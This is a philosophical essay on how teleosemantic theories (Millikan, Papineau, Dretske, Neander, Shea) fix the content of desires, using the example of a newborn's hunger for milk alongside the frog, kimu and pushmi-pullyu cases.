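# Teleosemantics and desires for objects the agent does not recognise

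## What a desire is for, and how an agent can fail to know it

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind that hold that what a mental state is about depends at least partly on function, meaning what the state or the systems that make and use it are supposed to do. Most work on these theories concerns beliefs and perceptions. Applied to desire, they seem to have the odd implication that an agent could want a thing it has never identified.

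A newborn baby who is hungry for the first time has never eaten or seen milk, and presumably has no idea that milk exists or that swallowing it would help. Yet she frets, turns her head and sucks at whatever touches her lips, and when milk comes she drinks until she is content. Most people would say that she wanted milk even before the first drop. The book chapter *The mind goes hunting* opens with a baby like this and makes the stronger claim that she "already knows what she needs". Her behaviour does not establish that much. Bertrand Russell, in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), pointed out that an animal's search for food is not enough to show that it has the thought of food, since instinct could produce each movement in turn without any foresight of where the movements lead. A sceptic could even deny that the baby wants anything yet, and say that she has only a drive, a motivational state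 tied to a bodily need. Her behaviour is compatible with all of these descriptions.

### Content and satisfaction

Philosophers call the aboutness of mental states intentionality, a term that covers far more than intending to do things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of wanting a mosquito to buzz off, which is about the mosquito and the possibility of its leaving. A state's intentional content is what it is about, or what it represents as being so or as something to be brought about. David Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, pictures content as a line separating the possibilities that would make a representation true from the rest. For the thought that Elvis Presley once visited Paris, the line separates the possibilities in which he went there from those in which he never did. For a desire, it separates the possibilities in which the person gets what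 she wants from those in which she does not. A desire's satisfaction condition is the state of affairs that must come about for the desire to be fulfilled.

Here, a desire is satisfied when what the agent wants comes about, whatever the agent feels. If a man wants his grandchildren to prosper after his death, his desire can be satisfied without his ever feeling anything about it. False good news about them would please him without satisfying the desire.

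Stating a desire's satisfaction condition takes more care than naming its object. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Nora wants tea, which could mean at least four things: having a cup soon without drinking it, having one someday without drinking it, drinking one soon, or drinking one someday. Presumably only drinking one soon would satisfy her. Most theorists therefore take desires to be for states of affairs and not just for things, and the entry extends the point to an owl that wants a vole. Some philosophers disagree, partly because they doubt that animals can grasp propositions. Even a careful statement can be incomplete, since Nora may object that she did not want stale tea or tea with arsenic in it. The problem is worse with the newborn because, unlike Nora, she cannot be asked whether she wants to have milk in her mouth, to swallow it, or to be full.

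One person can believe that it is raining while another wants it to rain. The belief and the desire have the same content but differ in how that content relates to the world. Elizabeth Anscombe explained the difference with two lists, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) recounts. A shopper fills her basket from a list, while a detective follows her and writes down what goes into the basket. The two lists may match word for word. But if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective should correct his list, whereas the shopper should change what is in the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list and desires like the shopper's, and philosophers call this contrast direction of fit. John Searle built it into a general theory of the mind. According to a review of his book in the Review of Metaphysics, *Intentionality* (1984),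 a state's content determines its conditions of satisfaction, and its type (believing, wanting, intending) determines its direction of fit.

Nobody has settled what the metaphor means literally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire mentions one reading on which the world *ought* to conform to desires and another on which desires merely *tend to cause* it to conform. *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (Lauria and Deonna 2017) lists the whole idea among the dogmas to re-examine. The blog post *Pleasure and Desire*, which cites Peter Carruthers's book *Human Motives* (2024), accepts that the urge to act has this direction of fit, but holds that the part of desire that figures directly in decisions is how good or bad an option feels. The rough contrast is still useful, and it shows what is strange about the newborn, who behaves like the shopper even though it is hard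 to say what in her serves as the list.

### Room for error

A theory of content has to allow for misrepresentation, which occurs when a state represents something as being so when it is not. A belief counts as the belief that today is sunny only if it would be false on a cloudy day. Misrepresentation is surprisingly hard to account for in naturalistic theories, which try to explain content in terms acceptable to the natural sciences, without treating aboutness as a basic feature of the world.

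The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) shows why with the crudest theory of the kind, on which a state represents cats if and only if cats always cause it. Suppose a small fox causes Joan to think there is a cat in front of her. Joan is wrong. But since a fox has caused a state of this type, the crude theory implies that the state is not about cats alone. Its content has to be something like "a cat or a small fox", which makes Joan right. Any other mistake would widen the content in the same way and so would not count as a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

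A theory of desire of the same kind would do no better. If a desire were for whatever it leads to, a baby whose hunger led her to suck the corner of a blanket would have wanted milk or a blanket corner, and no desire that led to anything could miss its object. (An unfulfilled desire is not a misrepresentation, because wanting milk does not represent milk as present, but it also requires a gap between what happens and what was supposed to happen.) Functions seem to allow for this gap. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can no longer do so, and this possibility of failure is a large part of why philosophers appeal to functions when they try to explain content.

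### Wanting under a description

People can think of one thing in two ways without realising that it is one thing. In a stock example repeated by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the ancient Greeks called Venus Hesperus when they saw it in the evening and Phosphorus when they saw it in the morning, and thought these were two stars. Gottlob Frege concluded that a concept has not only a thing it refers to but also a "mode of presentation", the way it presents that thing. Anscombe made a related point about action, that a single act can be intentional under one description and not under another. Oedipus intentionally struck a man without knowing that the man was his father, so he struck his father unintentionally.

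The same holds for wanting. Oedipus wanted to strike the stranger on the road and had no wish to strike his father, though the stranger was his father. Whether he "wanted to strike his father" depends on whether the question is about the man himself or about how Oedipus thought of him.

Teleosemantic theories mostly address what a desire is for, rather than how the agent thinks of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on them describes them as theories of referential content, the kind tied to truth and satisfaction conditions, and not of modes of presentation. So such a theory could show that a newborn's hunger is for milk without settling how she thinks of milk, or whether she thinks of it at all.

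### Four ways of not recognising what one wants

An object is unrecognised when an agent's desire is for it but the agent does not identify it as what they want. At least four situations fit this definition.

The agent may have no idea of the object, as with the newborn, if she has a desire at all. Russell gives the similar case of a bird building its first nest, which can hardly know that it will lay eggs there. Some philosophers would say that a mind with so little in it cannot have desires with definite objects. Searle held that a mental state has conditions of satisfaction only relative to a vast range of other mental states, and a baby a few minutes old has few of these. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Searle, John (1932–)* (1998) calls Searle's view mainstream though "not indisputable".

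An agent may also have the object in mind under another description. A diner wants to complain to the manager of a restaurant and grumbles about this to the woman at the next table, who is the manager. He knows what he wants and lacks only the fact that she is the manager, which she could tell him, whereas nothing anyone could say would help the newborn.

Sometimes an agent has a false belief about what she wants. A woman alone for the evening thinks she wants something to eat, but eating leaves her as restless as before because she wanted company. Russell thought such mistakes so common that a theory of desire unable to account for them must be wrong. In his example, a man whose lover has jilted him wants revenge, but his vanity and his picture of himself as civilised keep him from seeing it. He feels restless and comes to believe that he wants to travel round the world. The East disappoints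 him until he hears that someone has jilted her in turn, and then the tropical islands delight him. Russell added that the man's false belief produces a real desire to travel, strong enough to make him go. The man is right that he has this second desire, but fulfilling it does not satisfy his original desire for revenge, which he does not recognise.

Finally, the agent may not know that she has the desire, even if she knows what its object is. A man who envies a colleague may work against him, yet sincerely deny both the envy and any wish to see him fail. In a stranger example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a desire for a new inkstand makes someone clumsy enough to break the old one, without affecting her thoughts or feelings.

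Russell's terms make these failures easier to confuse. In his closing definitions, he calls a desire conscious when it is accompanied by a true belief about what will bring quiet, and unconscious otherwise. By that test the newborn, the jilted traveller and the envious colleague all have unconscious desires, although the newborn has no idea of the object, the traveller misinterprets his restlessness, and the colleague has not noticed that he wants anything. The failures can also occur together. Russell mentions erotic desire in people with little experience of its satisfaction, who may have a false belief about what they want partly because they have hardly any idea of the object. The newborn is the hardest case for theories of desire, because the diner, the traveller and the colleague each have *some* idea of the thing wanted, which a theorist can use to explain why the desire is for that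 thing.

### The object, the cause, the end and the good

An empty stomach helps to cause the baby's hunger, but she does not want an empty stomach. A desire's causes come before it, while its object usually lies in the future and may never exist. How the object comes about doesn't affect whether the desire is fulfilled. Mikhail Kissine gives the example of wanting a glass of water, which is satisfied wherever the water comes from. A glass that the waiter brought by mistake will do. How the result comes about does matter for intentions, since someone who intends to fetch a glass has not carried out that intention if the waiter brings it.

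What would end a desire also seems to differ from its object in some cases. A bad fright or nausea will end hunger for a while, but hungry people do not ordinarily want either. A desire can continue even after its object is obtained. Someone who wants her team to win goes on wanting it if she has not heard that it already has.

What a person wants may do her no good. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, lists desires that a favourite team should win, that other people should do the right thing, and that wrongdoers should suffer. It is far from obvious that a person's own life goes better whenever these things happen. A person can also not want something that does her good, as when a baby screams at an injection it needs.

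These distinctions are hard to apply to the newborn and her milk. Milk both ends her hunger and is good for her, so we cannot tell from her case alone which of these facts, if either, makes milk the object of her desire.

### The main answers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one theory of desire as the most widely held: to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Function-based theories hold instead that a desire is for the result it has the proper function of producing. An item's proper function is what it is supposed to do because of the past effects for which items of its kind were selected or copied. Russell held that a desire is for whatever state of affairs would end the agent's restlessness. Franz Brentano, whose phrase "in desire desired" the Encyclopedia quotes, held that nobody can desire an object without having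 it before the mind in some way. A view that goes back to Socrates holds that people want the good, even when they do not recognise it.

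## How biological function can fix what a mental state is about

On one view, a desire is for whatever it has the function of producing. The notion of function here comes from a more general theory, which philosophers have developed mainly for perception and belief. Ruth Millikan published the best-known definition of this notion in 1984, and most later theories build on her account or try to correct it.

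### Proper functions

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) gives a rough definition on which an item can get a proper function in two ways. One way is to be a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that did a certain thing, and to exist partly because they did it. A baby's heart has the function of pumping blood because her ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which helped them survive and pass on the genes for hearts. Those hearts also made a thumping noise, but making it is not a function because the noise does not help explain why hearts still exist. The definition also covers screwdrivers and words, which people keep copying because of what earlier ones did.

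Alternatively, an item may get its function from the device that made it. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, use the example of a chameleon. The mechanism that changes its colour has the function of matching its skin to whatever it is sitting on, so that predators will not see it. On an unfamiliar surface, its skin may show a pattern that no chameleon has shown before. The pattern has no ancestors, but it still has the function of hiding the animal, because that is what the mechanism produces patterns for. Millikan calls this a derived proper function. She needs it because people constantly have thoughts that nobody has had before. Kingsbury, in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, argues that critics who raise such thoughts as an objection have not paid enough attention to the theory's details.

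Since past performance fixes an item's function, the item need not perform it now. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. Even the typical item of a kind may fail, as when most mating displays attract no mate. Papineau calls sperm the standard illustration. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their function, because sperm exist today only because a few succeeded in the past. Millikan writes "Normal" with a capital N for the conditions that explain how items of a kind performed their function when they did. Artiga points out in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the presence of an egg is a Normal condition for sperm, even though very few sperm ever meet one.

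Robert Cummins defined functions without appeal to history. He identified a part's function with what it contributes to the abilities of a larger system, so clouds have the function of making rain in the water cycle. Millikan replies that a part must be able to do something before it can have a function in this sense, so a diseased heart that can't pump blood would not have the function of pumping it. Defining a function as what a part would do in normal conditions requires saying which conditions are normal, and they can't be the average ones. If every mouse except one were thrown into outer space, the average conditions for mice would be those of outer space, where the remaining mouse's main disposition would be to explode. Millikan concludes that normal conditions for a mouse have to be something like the ones in which its ancestors' dispositions helped them survive, so this definition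 also depends on history.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories, some of her opponents answer that biology can do without a notion of malfunction, and others that malfunctioning is just being statistically unusual. The second answer seems to fit sperm badly, since the unusual ones are the few that fertilise an egg. The historical definition also has awkward results. The most notorious is that an exact duplicate of a person, formed by accident, would have no functions. The definition also needs a limit on how far back to look. Selection favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flight, but flippers are not for flying, so some philosophers count only recent selection.

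### How functions allow for mistakes

The disjunction problem arose because, on the crude causal theory, every cause of a thought counts towards its content, even the fox that Joan took for a cat. One repair is to count only the causes that operate in good conditions, such as daylight and close range. A theorist then has to explain what makes conditions good, but cannot define them as the conditions in which only cats cause the thought, because singling out cats as the right cause assumes the content that needs explaining.

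Millikan (1991), in *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics*, gives a more general reason why simple theories fail. If a theory describes only the relation between a thinker and the world when she represents something truly, it cannot distinguish a false representation from no representation at all, because the relation may be missing in either case. A theory therefore has to explain what makes something a representation with a certain content before addressing whether it is true. Functions are suited to this because an item keeps its function even when it fails to perform it.

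Papineau illustrates the explanation with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys in Kenya. The monkeys run into the trees when they hear the call for leopards, look up at the call for eagles, and look down at the call for snakes. In his general scheme, an animal or one of its systems responds to a state R with behaviour B, and has the function of achieving some end E. R then represents the condition C that ensures that B will achieve E. In the eagle case, R is the call, B is looking up, and E is survival. Looking up helps a monkey survive if there is an eagle overhead, so the call represents C, the presence of an eagle.

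Suppose a fast-moving cloud makes a monkey give the eagle call. On the crude causal theory, the call would have to mean "eagle or cloud". On Papineau's theory, it still means "eagle", because monkeys gain nothing by looking up at clouds. Since there is no eagle, the call is false. Papineau holds that the call would mean "eagle" even if clouds and aeroplanes set off the great majority of eagle calls, though he does not claim that they do. Like the sperm that die, the false alarms may be far more common than the successes, but they do not explain why monkeys give the call and respond to it.

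### Millikan and Papineau on the consumer

In Millikan's terms, the monkey that calls is the producer of the representation and the monkeys that hear it are its consumers. Both roles can also belong to parts of one animal, where the consumer system is the part that uses the representation to guide what the animal does. Philosophers have argued most over the example of the frog. When something small, dark and moving passes in front of a frog, the frog's visual system sends a signal and its tongue shoots out. The visual system is the producer, and the mechanisms that control the snap are the consumer. In the wild this usually gets the frog an insect, but the frog will also snap at a small pellet. Philosophers disagree about whether the signal represents food, a fly, or just a small dark moving thing.

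Millikan's theory implies that the frog's signal represents food. The snapping mechanism has the function of feeding the frog, so the signal's content is whatever it had to correspond to when snapping fed the frog's ancestors. That was food within reach of the tongue. It did not have to be a fly, because other insects would also have fed them, but a small, dark, moving object such as a pellet would not have. A frog that snaps at a pellet therefore misrepresents it as food.

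It would be odd to say that the frog's signal represents oxygen, even though frogs also needed oxygen for snapping to feed them. Ryder and colleagues use beavers to explain how Millikan excludes oxygen. Beavers slap the water with their tails when they sense danger. A beaver needs oxygen to flee, but the time and place of the slaps vary with the time and place of danger, not with anything to do with oxygen. Millikan requires a systematic correspondence of this kind, which she calls a mapping rule, between a set of possible representations and a set of possible situations. Honeybee dances follow a richer mapping rule, in which the length and direction of the waggling part correspond to the distance and direction of nectar, so even a dance that no bee has danced before has a definite content.

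A harder problem is that many things besides a lack of food could have kept a snap from helping a frog. The fly might be infected, or a crow might be nearby. Karen Neander objected that the signal would then have to represent something like uninfected food with no crow about. Millikan replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, that the visual system could have the function of signalling something so specific only if the light reaching the eye carried information about it, which it does not. The eye cannot detect nutritional value either, so the reply depends on small dark moving things being food often enough for their appearance to carry information about food, while looking the same whether or not they are infected. Critics have disputed whether this is enough. The reply also makes the content depend partly on the producer, whereas Millikan's early statements of the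 theory seemed to make it depend only on the consumer.

Paul Pietroski's story about imaginary creatures called kimu raises what seems to me the most serious doubt about her answer.

The kimu are imaginary creatures who were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red triggers. They enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would willingly walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

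Millikan accepts this result. She argues that a state need not represent what causes it, since otherwise a tortoise could never represent something as food, because nutritional value is invisible. She also objects, in a reply that Ryder and colleagues summarise, that Pietroski attributes to the whole animal a content that belongs only to part of it. Carolyn Price defends Millikan by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing red is. The tortoise example suggests that content can go beyond what the senses respond to, but tortoises deal with food every day. It is much less clear that an animal can represent predators it would not recognise if they stood in front of it. The same doubt applies to desires for unrecognised objects.

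Papineau reaches the same answer about the frog by a slightly different argument. He appeals to the consumer's specific function, the most immediate thing it is supposed to do as part of a larger system. The heart's specific function is to pump blood. Pumping also helps to deliver oxygen, but if the lungs fail and no oxygen arrives, the heart has not malfunctioned. Similarly, the snapping mechanism has performed its specific function once it gets food into the frog, even if a diseased stomach makes the food useless. The signal therefore represents food, not whatever would help the frog survive.

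One could object that the most immediate effect of snapping is to get a small dark object into the mouth, so the signal would represent small dark objects. Papineau can answer that functions are always advantageous effects, and that catching something that is not food brings no advantage. This may not fully settle the matter. Papineau himself used to think that the mental states of animals without beliefs and desires had indeterminate contents.

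For creatures that do have beliefs, Papineau's earlier work explains a belief's content in terms of desire. The belief that there is food in the fridge is true under whatever condition guarantees that acting on it will satisfy the desires it combines with to produce the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two difficulties. First, going to the fridge also depends on beliefs about where the fridge is and where one is standing, so no single belief guarantees success. Papineau replies that the formula applies to sets of beliefs, and that comparing different sets reveals what each belief contributes. Second, success also depends on gravity and much else that a person may have no beliefs about, and it is unclear how Papineau should change the theory to allow for this.

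### Dretske and Neander on the producer

Fred Dretske began with the causes of a mental state. In his terminology, a state R indicates a condition C if C obtains and, under certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is one. A state cannot indicate a condition that does not obtain, so indication alone does not allow for error. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. Since a state can fail to perform its function, it can represent C when C does not obtain.

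He saw a problem with this himself. Some marine bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This looks like a mistake about where the oxygen-free water is, but we could equally say that the magnets' function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case they worked perfectly. Giving the bacteria a second sensor, for light, would not help, because the function could then be to indicate "magnetic north or dim light", and the disjunction problem would return in the description of the function.

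Dretske's first solution, in 1986, was to require learning. If an animal can learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant thing, its state cannot represent any fixed list of nearer signs. But if a frog's snapping is wholly inborn, this requirement implies that its signal has no determinate content, because food, a fly and a small dark moving thing all remain candidates. The requirement would also deny determinate content to inborn perception in general, which is hard to believe, and Dretske later seems to have dropped it as a general condition. Without it, he again needs a way to choose among the candidates.

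*Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* sets out two further objections from Millikan. Pheasants in one area may make the same tracks that are a sign of quail in the next. If tracks could carry information about quail only when the probability of quail was one, no animal could learn about quail from them. She also argues that carrying information cannot be a sign's function, because a sign's function is one of its effects, whereas the information it carries depends on what caused it.

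Neander's theory avoids the last objection because the function it appeals to belongs to the system that produces the sign, and selection can favour a visual system for responding to something. On her view, a perceptual state represents whatever the producing system has the function of responding to when it produces that state. Selection favoured frogs whose visual systems responded to small, dark, moving things. It cannot have favoured a response to nutritional value, since no frog's eyes were ever sensitive to that. So the frog's signal represents something small, dark and moving, and by the same reasoning the kimu represent red.

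The frog's eye also responds to the light that the insect reflects, so Neander has to explain why the signal does not represent light. She answers that the visual system responds to the light *as a means* of responding to the insect, and not the other way round. Some critics doubt that this fits with the rest of her theory. Peter Schulte thinks it does, but he has proposed changes to deal with cases such as smell. Neander supports her general approach by appealing to the science of vision. According to mainstream theories, the visual system represents the surface features of objects before it represents any deeper properties that matter for survival. Millikan's theory seems to imply that some animals represent only the deeper ones.

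The obvious objection to Neander's answer is that it implies a frog snapping at a pellet makes no mistake, since the pellet really is small, dark and moving. She can reply that frogs make other mistakes, so her theory still allows for misrepresentation. For example, a frog with damage to its thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. The frog that snaps at the pellet still fails to feed itself, but this is not a failure of perception.

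Ryder and colleagues report Millikan's own objection, which concerns beliefs that are true by luck. Someone may infer from bad evidence that a friend is in the next room, and happen to be right. The belief carries no information about the friend, but it is just as useful as one that does. Millikan concludes that selection favours systems for producing true representations, however they produce them. This is a good reason not to extend Neander's theory to all beliefs, but it has less force against her actual claim, which concerns only perception.

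### Shea's wider notion of function

Nicholas Shea's theory, published in 2018 as "varitel semantics", depends less on evolution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he looks for systems that produce some outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. Natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the organism's own survival must also have stabilised that outcome. Shea accepts functions that come from design as well. The system must produce the outcome through internal components that bear some useful relation to the surroundings, such as correlating with features of them or mirroring their structure. He does not require a separate producer and consumer, which suits brains whose parts are too interconnected to divide in that way.

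On Shea's account, the content of the frog's signal is most naturally "food". Catching food is the outcome that selection has stabilised, and the signal helps bring it about because it correlates with food. Since this reasoning is so close to Millikan's, the problem of the infected fly may return. Shea could reply, much as Millikan does, that the signal correlates no better with healthy flies than with flies in general.

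Other critics think Shea counts too many things as representations. A plant that closes its flowers in response to either cold or a change in the light produces an outcome that is minimally robust by his standard, although robustness is only one of his conditions and does not by itself qualify the plant. Shea's broader defence is that positing representations is justified by what they help to explain, and he argues at length that his conditions pick out states whose contents explain how a system succeeds. The critics doubt this too, and some deny that his distinction between what is and isn't a representation makes any important difference to how we should explain behaviour.

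### Could the signal mean "fly"?

Jerry Fodor, who considered a function-based theory and then rejected it, used the frog to argue that such theories cannot yield definite contents. If all flies in the frog's surroundings were small dark moving things, and all small dark moving things there were flies, then snapping at flies was exactly as good for frogs as snapping at small dark moving things. Fodor argued that the history of selection therefore cannot make one description of the function correct and the other wrong.

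Millikan can answer that flies helped frogs by being food, and Neander can answer that frogs' eyes were sensitive to size, colour and movement, not to species. Neither answer makes the signal mean "fly". Manolo Martínez defends a content close to "fly", arguing that the signal represents the natural kind that explains why small, dark, moving things are so often nutritious. Nicholas Agar includes all the properties that mattered to selection, so on his view the signal represents small, dark, moving food.

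Fodor's example is also easier than the real case, because in nature these properties do not always occur together. The frog's detector spread because it responded to small dark moving things, which helped the frog to catch them, which fed it, which helped it to survive and reproduce. Selection favoured the whole chain, and each theory needs a reason for choosing one link. Karl Bergman suggests that there may be no single right choice for the frog, which would explain why philosophers have disagreed about it for so long. He thinks this indeterminacy is mild, more like vagueness than a complete absence of meaning, and that there are good reasons to expect that human beliefs and desires do not share it. Some opponents take the history of disagreement as evidence that the whole project has failed, but one contributor to the blog discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, who thinks it does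 fail, admits that this argument is not very strong by itself.

### How much each theory covers

Millikan intends her theory to cover every kind of representation, including animal signals, maps and sentences as well as beliefs and desires. She includes derived functions and mapping rules largely to handle thoughts far more complicated than a frog's. Papineau's general scheme is nearly as broad. It applies to simple creatures and public signals, and he treats creatures with beliefs and desires as a special case. Dretske states his formula for representations in general, though he came to hold that a state can have the sort of content that explains behaviour only through learning. Shea focuses mainly on the representations that cognitive scientists find in parts of the mind and brain, and leaves ordinary beliefs and desires aside.

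Neander limits her theory to perception, with good reason. A theory on which states represent their Normal causes cannot by itself explain thoughts about tomorrow, because tomorrow does not cause them. Desires raise the same difficulty, since their objects usually lie in the future too.

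## The view that a desire is for what it has the function of bringing about

Although a future object cannot cause a desire, the desire can help to bring it about. A woman who wants ice cream walks to the shop and comes home with some. She also wears down her shoes and spoils her appetite for dinner, neither of which she wanted. A theory that looks to the effects of desires has to separate the object from such side effects. Papineau (1993), in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, does this by appealing to function, proposing that a desire's satisfaction condition is the effect that it is the desire's biological purpose to produce. Millikan gives a similar account, while Dretske defines the most basic desires by the results that can reward an animal and so shape what it learns to do.

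### Papineau's account

Papineau holds that the purposes of desires, like Millikan's functions, come from a past process of selection. People can feel thirst because thirst made their ancestors drink, so on this theory thirst is a desire to drink. He holds that learning, as well as natural selection, can give a desire its purpose, as when a pigeon comes to press a bar because pressing it has brought food.

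On Papineau's account, people have short-term goals, such as warmth, sex and chocolate ice cream, which have gone along with reproductive success often enough for selection to favour them. Evolution might instead have given people a single desire, to leave as many descendants as possible, but Papineau suspects that working out which action would best serve it each time would have been too much for human brains. As evidence that people have short-term goals, he notes that they go on eating chocolate after they learn that it only makes them fat, which a creature interested only in descendants would not do. They can also work out that a new shop round the corner will sell it, which an insect with fixed routines could not do. So the theory need not imply that everyone who wants chocolate really wants descendants, although Papineau still needs to explain why the desire is for the short-term goal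 and not for the later effects that also helped the desire to survive.

A person's desires change because different results suit her at different times, and her beliefs change because the best way of getting those results also varies. Unlike a desire, a belief has no result of its own to produce. Its purpose is to help satisfy the desires it acts with, and Papineau explains its truth condition in terms of that purpose. He concludes that desires come first in the explanation of content, because explaining what makes a belief true requires first explaining what a desire is for.

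One possible objection is that a belief does not always have to be true to serve its purpose. People who believe that they will not be hurt are less likely to flinch in battle, so selection may have favoured a tendency to believe this before an unavoidable fight, even when injury is likely. Papineau replies that preventing flinching is a special purpose, separate from the normal purpose of satisfying desires. He imagines Cuthbert Coward, who would far rather stay unhurt than win. Cuthbert comes to believe that he is in no danger, so he fights and gets hurt. His belief has served the special purpose of making him fight, but it would have satisfied his desire only if it had been true. On this theory, fulfilling a desire can also be bad for a person's biological prospects. If Cuthbert had run away, he would have missed his share of the spoils, but staying unhurt is still what his desire is for.

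Papineau's definition does not mention how the agent thinks of the result, so it implies that she could be wrong about what she wants. His account of how desires work is more restrictive. In the standard pattern, someone wants a result, believes that a certain action will produce it, and acts. She has to represent the result in some way for the belief and the desire to combine, even if she would not recognise it when she saw it. The newborn presumably has no beliefs about how to get milk. She sucks at whatever touches her lips, which makes her more like Papineau's insects than like the person looking for chocolate. His theory does not show that her hunger is a desire, though it can explain why, if it is one, it is for milk.

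### Whether the definitions are circular

Papineau defines truth in terms of satisfaction, so his theory would be circular if he also defined satisfaction in terms of truth. He therefore rejects defining a desire's satisfaction condition as whatever must result from acting on the desire when the beliefs behind the action are true. Adding this definition to his definition of truth, he writes, would be like trying to solve "a single equation with two unknowns", because both express the same principle, that actions based on true beliefs satisfy the desires behind them.

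Suppose a thirsty man goes to a well. On the obvious interpretation, he wants water and believes that there is water in the well, and if his belief is true he will get water. But we could also interpret him as wanting sand and believing that there is sand in the well. This fits the principle equally well, because if *that* belief is true he will get sand. The principle requires only that the contents of his beliefs and desires match, and they do on both interpretations. Papineau uses the desire's purpose to choose between them. People feel thirst because it led their ancestors to drink water, so the man's desire is for water, and his belief must then be about water too.

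For this to work, a desire's history must determine what it was selected for without our first having to know what anyone believed. The results of thirst depend on beliefs, which send one person to a well and another to a river. But the relevant history is causal. Thirst has combined with many different beliefs, and when it has helped people survive, it has done so by getting them to drink. A biologist could in principle discover this without interpreting anyone's beliefs.

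Fodor suspected that Millikan's version of the theory is circular. If she thinks that the desire to be rich and famous has the function of making people rich and famous, he suggested, she must have peeked at what the desire is for. Kingsbury answers that this is the easiest way for us to find out the function, but it is not how Millikan defines it. A desire's function is to bring about a certain state of affairs, and history determines which one, whether or not we know it. The same difficulty arises for anything that evolved, since we rarely have detailed evidence of its history. Kingsbury's reply clears the definition of circularity but leaves the theory hard to test. If we can identify a desire's function only by looking at what people seem to want, its function cannot give us independent evidence that they want it.

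Kingsbury objects to simple versions of the theory, including one on which a belief has the function of occurring when and only when something is the case. She argues that occurring at the right time is not one of a belief's effects, an objection that resembles Millikan's to Dretske. Papineau's first statement of his theory, on which a belief's purpose is to be "co-present" with some condition, is open to this objection. His fuller account avoids it by deriving the purpose of beliefs from the results they help desires produce.

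Even then, Kingsbury argues, truth is neither necessary nor sufficient for a belief to help satisfy a desire. A woman who wrongly expects rain may take an umbrella that keeps her dry when a water pipe bursts. A woman tied to a railway track may have only true beliefs about her situation, including that a train is coming, and still not survive. Papineau can accept the first example, because he claims only that true beliefs guarantee success, not that false ones always prevent it. He could reply to the second that the woman has no true belief that any action would save her, so hers is not a case of acting on true beliefs and failing.

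Two further objections are that people can want things nobody has wanted before, and that they can want things their desires do nothing to bring about, such as for the rain to stop. In both cases, there is no history of similar desires producing the result. Kingsbury thinks these examples defeat the simplest theory of desire but not Millikan's.

### Millikan on how desires cause their own fulfilment

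Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, classifies desires as directive representations. The function of these representations is to guide the systems that use them in producing what they represent, as a blueprint guides builders. A desire therefore has the function of helping to cause its own fulfilment.

Millikan allows that the overwhelming majority of desires may never be fulfilled, and that some, such as the desire to square the circle, never could be. Desires get their functions from the successes, as sperm do, even though few sperm fertilise an egg. The systems that make and use desires survived because, in enough cases, they produced a desire whose fulfilment would benefit the animal and then moved the animal to fulfil it.

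A desire to climb Mount Everest backwards may have no predecessors, but it can have a derived function, as the chameleon's new skin pattern does. To explain why the desire is for climbing Everest backwards and not for something else, Millikan also needs a mapping rule like the one for honeybee dances. Human desires, like the dances, are systematically related to one another. The desire for the rain to stop has something in common with the desire for the music to stop, and something else in common with the desire for the rain to start. According to Kingsbury, the rule that accounts for the past success of the whole system also covers desires that have never helped to fulfil themselves.

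This answer is reasonable in outline, but it depends heavily on a rule that is much harder to state for people than for bees, whose dances and flights a biologist can measure. For example, a person can want to square the circle, which is impossible, so there is no possible situation for the rule to assign to that desire.

### Representations that both describe and direct

When a hen finds food, she calls her chicks. The function of the call is to get them to come and eat, so it is directive. It can perform this function only if there is food where the hen is, so it also describes the situation. Millikan calls representations that do both "pushmi-pullyu", after a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

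The hen's call describes there being food here and directs the chicks to come and eat. Millikan thinks that human intentions are probably pushmi-pullyu representations that describe and direct the same thing. Suppose a man intends to spend Friday in Leeds. The intention guides him to Leeds, and he can also use it as a description of his future when a friend suggests meeting in London that day. Millikan suggests that it would be wasteful for the brain to have evolved a second representation of the same fact.

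She also argues that these representations are more primitive than a belief combined with a desire. A chick that worked by belief and desire would believe that there was food near the hen, combine this with a desire to eat, and infer that it should go there. Real chicks presumably just hear the call and go. An animal can't use a pure description or a goal until it can combine the two. Beliefs and desires therefore require some capacity for practical reasoning, and Millikan expects them to have evolved later.

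This makes it doubtful that a newborn's hunger is a desire in Millikan's sense. If the hunger directly makes her turn her head and suck, it may be a pushmi-pullyu representation, which both describes her body as short of food and directs her to feed. Millikan's own example of a baby is an infant whom researchers observed copying facial expressions forty minutes after birth. Millikan speculates that a single representation might both picture what the other person is doing and direct the baby to do it.

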